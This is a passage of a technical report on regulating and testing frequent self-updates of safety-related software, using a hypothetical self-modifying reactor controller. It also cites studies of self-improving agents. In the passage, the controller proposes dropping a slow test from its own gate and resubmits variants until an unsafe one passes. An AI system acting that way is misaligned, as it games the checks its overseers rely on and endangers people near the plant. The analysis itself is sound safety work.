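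The webinar's worked example is a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to find lesions faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model with data collected as the protocol prescribes. Processing becomes 20% faster, and accuracy in tests is statistically equivalent to the original. The manufacturer can document the change and release it without going back to the FDA.

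The manufacturer then wants to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug. This change needs a new submission because the plan does not mention it and it could significantly affect safety. The authorisation covers the method as well as the result, so the manufacturer would also need a new submission if it retrained the software for speed but skipped a test in the protocol, and skipping that test could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

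This is a legally binding, test-based gate that the FDA reviews once and the manufacturer applies to each change. None of the three parts requires a formal proof, although a manufacturer could include one in the protocol. The gate's legal status does not establish how much confidence its tests can give.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer must compare the device after each individual change with the unmodified device. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. An assessor reviewing a plan with both the slower filter and the two-reading rule would have had to consider their combined delay, which could exceed the reactor's pressure margin.

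#### Automatic and manual release

The description must state whether each change will be manual (involving human input, review or a decision) or automatic (installed by software alone). It must also state whether every device will receive the same change or whether devices will change locally, for example at one hospital. Local changes are harder to oversee because they leave the manufacturer with many versions in use.

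FDA staff accept automatic changes in principle, though they describe such changes as having "an additional degree of complexity". They advise manufacturers to define boundaries or guardrails for the range of automatic updates, and encourage them to consult the agency early about automatic or local changes. Whether the FDA accepts a particular change depends on the device's benefits and risks. A person therefore has to have reviewed the limits and acceptance criteria, but does not have to release every change.

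The FDA prefers a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. It suggests three kinds for AI: improved measured performance after retraining, new sources of input or compatible equipment, and use in a particular subgroup of the patients for whom it authorised the device. The changes should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness and keep the device within its intended use. One described change can cover many later updates, so a manufacturer with a short list can still update often, but it cannot request permission to change the code in whatever way seems helpful.

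A manufacturer also generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself. The FDA authorises a plan together with a specific version of the device, and the plan is tied to that version. If the reactor controller were a medical device, its proposal to drop the slow simulation from the gate's test suite would be a change to the protocol, and the controller could not approve that change by passing the remaining tests.

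Changes outside a plan go through the manufacturer's ordinary software process, which for most manufacturers follows IEC 62304, the standard for the life cycle of medical software. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard treats later changes as maintenance. The manufacturer assesses the risk each change introduces and retests the untouched software around it.

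### Machinery law in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It is the only law discussed here that explicitly covers safety functions whose behaviour evolves. It could apply to driven parts of a chemical plant, such as a reactor's stirrer, but the vessel comes mainly under pressure equipment law.

The regulation lists the products for which a manufacturer must involve an outside assessor, even if it has followed a harmonised standard. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, though the assessor has to examine only those systems.

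The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a protective stop that keeps learning at the customer's site. It is less clear whether it covers a neural network that the manufacturer trained and then froze, since its behaviour came from learning but no longer changes. A cautious manufacturer would plan for an outside assessment in both cases.

Annex III of the regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A machine may therefore adapt itself in service as long as its safety functions stay within limits that a person analysed beforehand. The reactor controller's two-reading rule delays every genuine trip, so it would be hard to defend under this requirement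 unless the manufacturer had already analysed the longer delay.

The control system must also keep a machine with evolving behaviour within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must log each uploaded version of its safety software and keep the log for five years after the upload. At the reactor's pace of change, the log would gain 1,000 entries in five years if every proposal went into safety software, but only one or two for a trip that changes once or twice in that time.

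Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a physical or digital change made after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard or increase a risk enough that the machine needs protective devices that alter its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. If an operator let a controller rewrite itself beyond what the manufacturer had planned, the operator would probably take on those duties, since there is no other candidate under the law.

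### The AI Act and changes determined in advance

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has a similar definition but covers more changes. A change is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems and the provider, the company responsible for putting the system on the market, did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. A change to the intended purpose that the provider assessed also counts. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment.

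Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This is close to the FDA's plan. A provider could specify that a model will retrain each month on new data, within stated performance limits, without a new assessment each time. The Act requires people to be able to oversee a high-risk system, but it does not require a person to release each predetermined change.

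The FDA always reviews a PCCP, but under the AI Act the reviewer of a plan of changes depends on how the system becomes high-risk. For most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including safety components in gas and electricity supply, providers assess their own systems. If the provider also writes the plan, nobody outside the company has to agree to it. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own law, and it counts as high-risk only if that procedure involves an outside assessor.

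The reactor's ordinary controller would probably not be high-risk under either route. Annex III does not list chemical production, and a controller that only regulates temperature and pressure is not normally a safety component. An AI-based pressure trip might well be high-risk, because pressure equipment is among the products that the Act lists. Like any scheme based on component labels, this one can miss a controller that is outside the high-risk class but increases the demands on a trip.

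None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies well before then, so machine builders will have to comply with its rules on self-evolving behaviour first. They should also check which duties in the amended AI Act apply directly to machinery.

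### Aviation

In civil aviation, every change to an approved aircraft design needs approval, and the class of the change determines who gives it. Under the rules of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major. A company that EASA has approved as a design organisation can classify changes and approve the minor ones itself. Major changes usually go to the agency for approval.

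Engineers use a change impact analysis to find out what a software change affects. DO-178C, the standard that authorities accept for airborne software, requires them to identify what the change touches and repeat any verification it invalidates. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises that the analysis cover timing and memory margins, data flow, inputs and outputs, and the partitions that keep functions apart. Analyzing data flow would reveal the pressure signal that the reactor's controller and trip share.

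DO-178C also grades software from Level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA's guidance classifies changes by software level and kind of change. Where a failure could have serious effects, a change to the executable code of Level A or Level B software is major unless it only varies a parameter within a range that engineers verified for the previous certification. At Level C, only deep changes, such as re-engineering the software for a new processor, and moves from one level to another are major.

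Of the rules described here, this one is the closest to a table of change tiers. It considers both how dependable the function must be and what kind of edit is made, and it treats changing a number within a verified range differently from introducing new code. The reactor's gain change fits this exception, but the rewritten control law does not, however small the edit.

DO-178C has two further provisions for changes after certification. Engineers can verify a file of parameters separately from the program that reads it if they have shown that the program handles every file of the permitted form correctly. The standard also allows user-modifiable software, which an airline may change without review by the authority or the manufacturer, within constraints set during the original certification. An airline might adapt a checklist display this way, but could not rewrite the flight controls. The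 developer must protect the rest of the software from the modifiable part.

Both provisions cover changes that people make. The aviation bodies have so far been stricter than the FDA about learning in service. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that developers train offline and freeze by the time of approval. The engineering standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, drafted their joint process standard for aeronautical AI, ARP6983/ED-324, with the same restriction. A manufacturer could train a better model on flight data that an airline collected, but the new model would need approval as a design change. Neither document gives applicants an accepted way to show that learning in flight is safe, though neither permanently bans it.

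### The pre-authorised envelope

The table sets out how the sectors differ on the three questions.

| Sector | What triggers renewed approval | Approval in advance | Self-change in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | An update that affects the type approval | No approval for classes of update; the manufacturer's certified process decides which updates go back | No procedure for it; the manufacturer documents and releases each update |
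| Medical devices (US) | A change outside the authorised plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes, through a PCCP that the FDA reviews | Possible within the plan's limits |
| Machinery (EU, from January 2027) | An unplanned change that raises risk enough to need certain new protective measures | Yes, for changes that the manufacturer plans and assesses | Possible within analysed limits, but not where it could make a safety function hazardous |
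| High-risk AI (EU, from December 2027 or August 2028) | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Yes, for changes described at the initial assessment | Possible for predetermined changes |
| Civil aviation | Every design change, with major changes usually going to the authority | Only for verified parameter ranges and user-modifiable software | No accepted method for learning in service |

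Regulators have two ways to avoid examining every update. One is to approve an organisation and trust its judgement. Vehicle authorities do this by certifying an update process, and EASA does it by approving a design organisation. This approach depends on competent people who classify each change and are accountable for the result. A self-modifying controller could classify its own changes, but it has no professional standing to lose, and the certificate would in effect cover its update mechanism.

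The other way is a pre-authorised envelope, in which an assessor or regulator approves a set of future changes in advance, along with their limits and checks. The PCCP is the fullest version, and the AI Act's predetermined changes and aviation's verified parameter ranges work on the same principle. An envelope suits automatic updates better than trust in an organisation does, because people make the judgement before the software proposes anything. The only remaining step for each change is to establish whether it is within the limits and has passed the checks, which a program can often do.

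This makes the envelope the nearest thing in existing law to a lighter change tier. It reduces the approval work for each change, but not necessarily the evidence required. A manufacturer that makes 200 changes a year under a PCCP does not have to wait for a regulator each time, but it still has to run every test in the protocol. If the protocol called for a machine-checked proof, the manufacturer would have to produce one for each change.

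The analysed range can serve as the envelope for the reactor's gain. An envelope for new control laws is harder to write. It might require that valve commands stay within range, that simulated pressure stays below a limit under a fixed set of disturbances, and that the law never touches the trip's signal path. If the operator cannot write down or check such conditions, the envelope has no clear limits and each new law needs its own review.

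The operator would also lack the legal backing that section 515C gives a device maker. The model change protocol in TR 5469 has much the same structure, but that report is only informative. An operator could agree an envelope with its independent assessor and include it in the safety case, but that agreement would not bind an inspector who disagreed after an incident.

Such an envelope should also expire. An update process certificate under Regulation 156 lasts at most three years, and a PCCP applies only to the device version the FDA authorised with it. The reactor's analysed range needs a limit too, because the plant ages. With a three-year limit, the controller would make about 600 proposals before anyone had to review the range again. That is probably too long for a plant that ages quickly, and the operator would do better to tie the expiry to measured changes in the plant as well as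 to elapsed time.

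## How much can testing show about a single update?

A pre-authorised envelope fixes in advance which tests an update must pass, but not how strongly a pass shows that the update is safe. Suppose the reactor controller installs a new control law, which runs for 44 hours without a dangerous failure before the next one replaces it. Some fairly bad software would also run that long without a dangerous failure, but we can use statistics to estimate how high the control law's rate of dangerous failures could be.

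### Counting failure-free hours

Take software that fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). If λ is the highest rate the operator will accept, software that bad should have little chance of surviving the test. For a confidence level *C* of 99%, its chance must be no more than 1 − *C*, or 1%. Setting e^(−λ*t*) equal to 1 − *C* gives the length of test needed:

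*t* = −ln(1 − *C*)/λ.

At 99% confidence, −ln(1 − *C*) is about 4.6, so the test must last 4.6 times the average time between failures that the operator wants to claim. A function that works on demand has a probability *p* of failing each time. It gets through *n* demands with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the number of failure-free demands needed is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *p*).

The table applies both formulas, at 99% confidence, to the least demanding end of each SIL band. A test of the listed length with no failures is therefore only just enough to support that level.

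| SIL | Failure-free hours (high demand or continuous) | Time for one plant | Time for 1,000 units | Failure-free demands (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days | 44 |
| 2 | 4.6 million | 530 years | 6 months | 459 |
| 3 | 46 million | 5,300 years | 5.3 years | 4,603 |
| 4 | 460 million | 53,000 years | 53 years | 46,050 |

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 has a similar table with figures ten times as high, because it uses the stricter end of each band. The annex also gives figures for 95% confidence, where the factor is 3 instead of 4.6.

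Here, 99% confidence means that software exactly at the limit would fail such a test 99 times in 100. The chance that software which passes is good enough can differ from 99%, because it also depends on how good the software was likely to be before the test.

For the reactor's new control law, 44 hours without a dangerous failure rule out only software that fails dangerously more often than about once every 9.5 hours. If 1,000 identical reactors each ran the same law for 44 hours without a dangerous failure, the limit would improve to about once every 9,500 hours, still only about a tenth of the interval SIL 1 requires.

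The figures in the table also apply only if nothing fails during the test. Allowing one failure requires about 44% more running time. If engineers correct the fault instead, they have a new version, and the count of running time starts again from zero.

### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that a system's failure rate is as low as some uses require. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Seeing a failure would take over a million years on average when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

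Fixing faults found during testing does not help enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended the trend and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults show up more and more rarely.

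A controller that generates code could easily write three versions of each control law and follow the majority, but it would be hard to test whether the versions fail independently. If each version failed once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures even if they happened once in 100,000 hours. In an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three versions from the same code generator could easily share a mistake too.

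Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. By their analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about some software and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours. The observer should therefore give the software a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again. To be 99% sure that a control law will survive its 44 hours in service, the observer would first need to see about 4,360 failure-free hours, or six months.

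The operator might point to the controller's record instead. By a related formula, a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* has an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding next time. After 200 good updates in a row, the next would still have a 1 in 202 chance of being bad. Littlewood and Strigini think the assumptions behind this formula are probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from earlier ones in some important way. The operator would also have to know that all 200 updates were good, not just that none had caused trouble yet.

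Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment is right, including the oracle, the part that decides whether each output is correct. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence engineers can feasibly collect.

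### Functions that act rarely

Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run through quickly. If a system receives ten inputs a second and each test runs in real time, meeting their one-in-a-billion target takes more than a million years of testing. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, it takes 16 days.

The reactor's trip is closer to the slow system. At one demand a year, 459 real demands would take 459 years. A test rig that feeds the safety controller a simulated pressure rise every minute could produce that many in under eight hours. However, the SIL 2 limit applies to the whole function, including the transmitter and the valve. If the software is allowed only a tenth of the permitted failure probability, the test needs 4,603 demands, which would take the rig a little over three days.

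Annex D requires test demands to follow the same distribution as real ones and to be independent of each other, and the testers must be able to detect any failure. It also requires more than 100 tests, so the 44 demands for SIL 1 would not be enough. Playing the same pressure rise 459 times would test only one case, so the rig needs to produce slow and fast rises, noisy signals, and rises that begin just after a restart. A plant with one demand a year has few real examples to copy, and a new control law could produce pressure rises unlike any of them.

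### When a clean record misleads

Some engineers reject this use of statistics. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on software reliability models because its drafters did not trust the results of the available methods. Daniels and Tudor object in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) that software does not have a constant probability of failure, because it carries information over from one run to the next and its surroundings change.

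One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then fail. A fleet of 1,000 copies would accumulate 35 million fault-free hours, easily enough for SIL 2 in the table, before they all failed on the same day. For the same reason, fleet hours are weaker evidence than they seem. A thousand units can reach the SIL 1 figure in 19 days, but that test would not reveal a counter that overflows on day 20.

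*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The objections show how hard it is to meet the conditions for using the formulas, but they do not undermine the formulas. Most of the problems Daniels and Tudor describe make a clean record look better than it is. The amounts of testing in the table are therefore best treated as minimums. Less testing cannot support the claim by itself, and the listed amount supports it only if the conditions hold.

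### Keeping evidence from the previous version

A controller that changes every 44 hours will never build up a useful record if every update resets the count to zero. The obvious remedy is to include the service history of earlier versions. Engineers call software "proven in use" when they rely on its service history in place of some of the usual tests or development evidence.

Under Annex D, this history counts only if the new system uses the identical software version, receives a similar pattern of inputs, and has an effective system for reporting failures. The first condition is strict because small edits to software, unlike small changes to the thickness of a steel bracket, can have large effects. A program that has "less than" where it should have "greater than" may do the opposite of what its designer intended. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit to how much a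 bad fix can reduce reliability.

Daniels and Tudor would let engineers keep old data if they can justify why the change does not invalidate it. For the reactor, engineers would have to show which modules the edit leaves alone, and that it does not affect those modules' timing, memory or inputs. Changes to inputs are easy to overlook. For example, a new control law may keep the vessel hotter than the old one did, so that an unchanged alarm module receives temperatures it rarely received before. The module's service history would then come from operating conditions that no longer hold.

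Good records make this work easier. Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed labelling each item of evidence with its own version number and the versions of everything used to produce it. A program can then flag evidence based on an outdated version, though engineers still have to decide whether the difference matters. Failure logs also need to record the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Logs for a trip should always distinguish false alarms from missed emergencies.

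#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Even when the old evidence is relevant, an assessor has to decide how much it should count. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few assessors could justify a prior in such detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one or two statements, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

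Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the trip software fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and wants to be 99% sure that it fails at most once in 100. In the worst case, the 80% all sits at exactly 1 in 1,000, and the other 20% sits just above 1 in 100, where unacceptable software is hardest to catch. After *n* clean demands, the odds in favour of the claim are

(0.8/0.2) × (0.999/0.99)^*n*.

These odds reach 99 to 1 after 355 demands, compared with 459 in the table. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs 508. The comparison is rough because "99%" means something different in each method. The prior belief saves some testing, but the assessor must justify it, for example with a proof or a design review. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from operational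 testing. When test results may depend on one another, even a run of successes can eventually lower confidence.

The same method can carry evidence across a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

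The car's software stays the same in the example, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier studies that apply similar reasoning to a system after an improvement. In either case, the calculation requires a reason to believe that the new version is no worse. An engineer who replaces one faulty line can often give such a reason. But when a controller rewrites its control law to save coolant, the purpose of the change is unrelated to safety, so the operator should not assume 90% confidence without independent evidence.

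When a controller is updated often, its operator may care less about a control law's long-run failure rate than about its chance of running without failure for the next 44 hours. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case values for this kind of probability.

### From regression tests to rollback

Most operators require an update to pass a series of cheaper checks rather than one long test. Each check can find faults that the others miss.

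Regression tests usually come first. They take minutes and are good at catching a deleted alarm or a reversed sign. They often miss faults in new behaviour, because they cover only cases somebody thought to write down. If the new control law has a special mode for very low feed rates, the old tests may never trigger it.

Simulation connects the new law to a model of the reactor, so that its commands affect the temperatures it reads next. Engineers can use it to find out whether the law overcorrects and makes the temperature swing, and to test emergencies that nobody would cause on purpose. It is also the only practical way to accumulate many hours of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on the road and more than 10 billion in simulation. But a simulator cannot reveal a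 danger that its model leaves out. If the real coolant valve sticks and the simulated one doesn't, a law that depends on the valve responding quickly can pass every simulated run.

In shadow operation, the new law receives live readings from the plant and calculates commands, but the old law stays in control. This exposes the new law to real noise, failed sensors and strange combinations of readings, and can reveal crashes, missed deadlines and plainly wrong commands. It cannot show how the plant would have responded to those commands. If the new law commands more coolant than the old one supplies, the vessel stays warm and the new law commands still more. After an hour its commands may look absurd, even though it would have worked well in control. A law that would have made the temperature swing can also look stable, because the old law is keeping the plant steady. Salako and Muhammad describe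 a similar problem with safety monitors in cars, where braking without an accident does not prove that the car needed to brake. Engineers have to use a model to estimate what would have happened otherwise, which brings back the weaknesses of simulation.

Limited release puts the new version in control of a few units, or of one unit for a short time. It is the first gate that tests the real software on the real plant, where failures have consequences. Ten reactors running for a week would provide 1,680 hours. If no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the trial would rule out, at 99% confidence, a rate higher than about one in 365 hours. It would provide no useful evidence about rarer faults, or about summer operation if the trial took place in winter. Salako and Muhammad describe a more careful version by Bishop and colleagues, who tie each stage of a release to a conservative prediction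 of how long the system will run without failure. Few units run the new version at first, and the release expands only as evidence accumulates. An operator with one reactor cannot stage a release across a fleet, but could begin with a less hazardous batch or limit how far the new control law may move the valves.

Rollback, the return to the previous version, limits how long a known fault can do harm. It doesn't detect faults, so somebody or something else must notice them in time. If a runaway reaction takes two minutes to burst a vessel, a rollback that takes ten minutes is too slow to prevent it. The old version must also be able to take over from whatever state the new one has left behind. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that saved memories, learned skills and external files can preserve an update's influence after its code has been removed.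 For example, if the new control law has recalibrated a sensor table, restoring the old law without the old table creates a combination that nobody has tested.

### Tesla's October 2021 release

Tesla's version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver, went through several of these gates. The company's testers found a problem with some left turns, and Tesla delayed the release to fix it. On 23 October 2021, it began sending the update to a limited group of early-access owners. Drivers soon reported false collision warnings and unexpected automatic braking. Tesla returned cars to the previous version and issued a corrected one within about two days.

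Tesla's recall, filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covered 11,704 vehicles. When a car woke from certain standby modes, communication between two of its chips could break down. The software that processed the camera images then ran less consistently and could misjudge the speed of other vehicles, which triggered the warnings and the braking. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and by 29 October more than 99.8% of the vehicles had received a corrected version.

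This is the kind of fault Daniels and Tudor had in mind, because it depended on what the car had been doing before the drive began. A test that always starts from a fresh boot would miss it. The fault was common, so it showed up quickly in the limited release. If each car drove for an hour a day, the group would need 39 days without a failure to support even the SIL 1 rate, so a much rarer braking fault could have gone unnoticed for a long time. Rollback also worked, but only after the fault had reached drivers on public roads, and it would not have helped someone whose car had already braked in front of a lorry.

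### Where tests are enough

For a function in low-demand mode, a test-based gate can support a SIL 1 or SIL 2 claim by itself. The test demands must cover the real range, including any new kinds the update could cause, and start from varied internal states. The tested version must pass every test and be the one that goes into service, on the same hardware.

At SIL 3, running the 4,603 demands is still practical, but the test rig's accuracy becomes the main weakness. If the rig misrepresents one real demand in 500, the software could fail on all of those and still pass every test. The actual failure probability would then be 0.002, twice the SIL 3 limit. More runs on the same rig would not reveal this, so a SIL 3 claim needs other evidence, such as a proof or an independent analysis. The problem is ten times harder at SIL 4. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft UK nuclear guidance from 1991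 under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, the rate at which SIL 4 begins.

Functions in high-demand or continuous mode are much harder to test between frequent updates. An operator would need nearly 10,500 identical plants to reach the SIL 1 figure in 44 hours of real operation. A fleet of 1,000 units could support SIL 1 in 19 days or SIL 2 in six months, but only if the software stayed unchanged. A single plant would take too long to support either level through real operation.

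The reactor's controller is not a safety function, so a weaker claim is enough for it. Suppose the operator will accept a control law that causes no more than one demand a year on the trip. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4.6 years of running without a demand. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant would need about 40 hours, and ten such simulators would need four. Tests can therefore support this claim for a new control law, provided that the simulator reproduces the events that cause demands on this reactor's trip and that the law cannot affect how the trip works. The pressure filter doesn't meet the second condition, however many hours of simulation it passes. The 99% applies to only one update, and the controller will submit about 200 a year to the same tests.

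## What happens to risk when hundreds of updates pass the same gate?

Suppose 5% of the reactor controller's 200 proposals a year are unsafe, and the gate's false acceptance rate is 2%. The controller then makes ten unsafe proposals a year, and the gate lets through an average of 0.2 of them, or one every five years.

Anyone who looked at a single update would see little to worry about. If the gate also accepts 90% of the safe proposals, the plant installs about 171 updates a year, and only about one in 860 is unsafe. But each proposal has a chance of 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, of being unsafe and getting through. The chance that at least one of *n* proposals does so is

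1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*,

which comes to 18% after a year and 63% after five years.

| Proposals a year | Unsafe share | False acceptance rate | Expected unsafe installations a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 2% | 0.2 | 18% | 63% |
| 200 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 0.02 | 2% | 10% |
| 200 | 20% | 2% | 0.8 | 55% | 98% |
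| 1,000 | 5% | 2% | 1 | 63% | 99% |

Making a tenth as many proposals lowers the risk as much as making the gate ten times less likely to pass an unsafe one. To bring the five-year chance down to 1% at the original pace, the gate could pass only one in every 5,000 unsafe proposals. That would be very hard to demonstrate, because by the formula for failure-free demands, engineers would have to feed the gate about 23,000 changes they knew to be unsafe and see it reject every one. Even then, the planted faults might not resemble those in the changes the controller actually proposes.

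If an unsafe update is installed, the reactor's trip can still prevent an accident. Suppose there are 0.2 unsafe installations a year, each causes one demand on the trip, and the trip fails on 0.005 of demands. Unsafe updates then lead to the dangerous event 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. This estimate holds only if the update doesn't affect the trip, so it doesn't cover changes to the shared pressure filter.

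### Updates that depend on one another

The percentages assume that the proposals are independent and that each has the same chance of being unsafe and getting through. Dependence changes how failures cluster, but it doesn't change the expected number of unsafe installations, and the chance of at least one cannot exceed that number. Suppose the gate's simulator leaves out a sticking valve, and one year in 50 the controller finds this flaw and gets all ten of its unsafe proposals through. The average is still 0.2 unsafe installations a year, and the chance of any in a given year is only 2%, but when they do occur, the plant installs ten unsafe control laws in the same year.

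The false acceptance rate can also rise over time. If the controller responds to each rejection by submitting a slightly different version, and each unsafe version has an independent 2% chance of passing, at least one of ten will pass about 18% of the time. Any search that keeps whatever passes will tend to find unsafe versions that the tests miss.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often a gate accepts changes that don't help, using software agents that edit their own prompts, memory and workflows. They first used a gate that accepted any change with a higher score on a sample of validation tasks. Over 30 rounds, an average of 46% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate test tasks. Some had scored higher by chance, and others had adapted to validation tasks that the gate reused. The tasks were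 question answering and programming, so a bad change lowered scores but endangered nobody. A reactor gate that replays the same simulated disturbances 200 times a year has the same weakness.

### A lifetime error budget

An operator can set a limit in advance on the chance of ever installing an unsafe update, then divide that limit among the tests. Each test's share, called its level, is the highest chance it may have of accepting an unsafe update. If the levels add up to 5%, the chance of accepting even one unsafe update is at most 5%, provided each level holds whatever happened in earlier rounds.

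If the operator plans to retire the controller after 1,000 proposals, every test can have a level of 0.00005. Without a planned end, the levels must shrink so that their sum stays finite. A common rule gives the *k*th test

0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

Each term equals 0.05/*k* − 0.05/(*k* + 1), so neighbouring terms cancel and the sum never exceeds 0.05. The first test gets 0.025 and the thousandth gets 0.00000005.

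For the reactor, we can calculate how the stricter levels affect testing. Showing with 99% confidence that a control law causes at most one demand on the trip per year took 4.6 simulated years without a demand. At level α, it takes −ln α years. The table assumes ten simulators, each running 1,000 times faster than the plant, and defines a good law as one that causes a demand once in ten years.

| Test | Level | Simulated years without a demand | Computing time | Chance that a good law passes |
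|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 99% confidence | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4 hours | 63% |
| Any of 1,000, equal levels | 0.00005 | 9.9 | 9 hours | 37% |
| 1st, shrinking levels | 0.025 | 3.7 | 3 hours | 69% |
| 200th, shrinking levels | 0.0000012 | 13.6 | 12 hours | 26% |
| 1,000th, shrinking levels | 0.00000005 | 16.8 | 15 hours | 19% |

The thousandth test is 500,000 times stricter than the first but takes less than five times as long, and it still fits into the 44 hours between proposals. The main drawback is that the gate rejects good updates. A longer test gives a good law more time to cause one of its rare demands, and the law fails if it causes even one.

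The budget also covers only random errors. A level of one in 20 million means little if there is a 1% chance that the simulator misrepresents the coolant valve, because that error would affect every test in the same way. The operator cannot renew the budget each year either, because five yearly budgets of 5% allow a total risk of up to 25%.

### Testing by betting

A fixed-length test gives a valid answer only at the end. If engineers check the results every hour and stop as soon as these look good, they accept more bad updates than the test's significance level allows. Sequential tests avoid this problem. Some use e-values, which measure evidence as if it were winnings from a series of bets.

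Suppose the simulator runs the old and new control laws through the same series of random disturbances and records which law kept the pressure lower each time. The gate keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.2 when the new law wins and by 0.8 when it loses. If the new law is no better, it wins at most half the time, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score *ever* reaches 1/α to at most α. The gate can therefore check the score after every disturbance and accept the new law as soon as the score reaches 1/α.

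At a level of 0.05, the target is 20 units, which takes 17 wins in a row to reach. Under the shrinking rule, the tenth test has a target of 2,200 units, which takes 43. A control law that sometimes loses needs many more trials.

### The statistical Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Nobody can produce such proofs for most machine-learning systems. In *SGM*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a statistical test and a lifetime error budget, and called the result a statistical Gödel machine. In their experiments, short screening runs reject weak proposals, and promising ones get longer confirmation runs on separate data. In one version of the scheme, only the confirmation runs use up the error budget.

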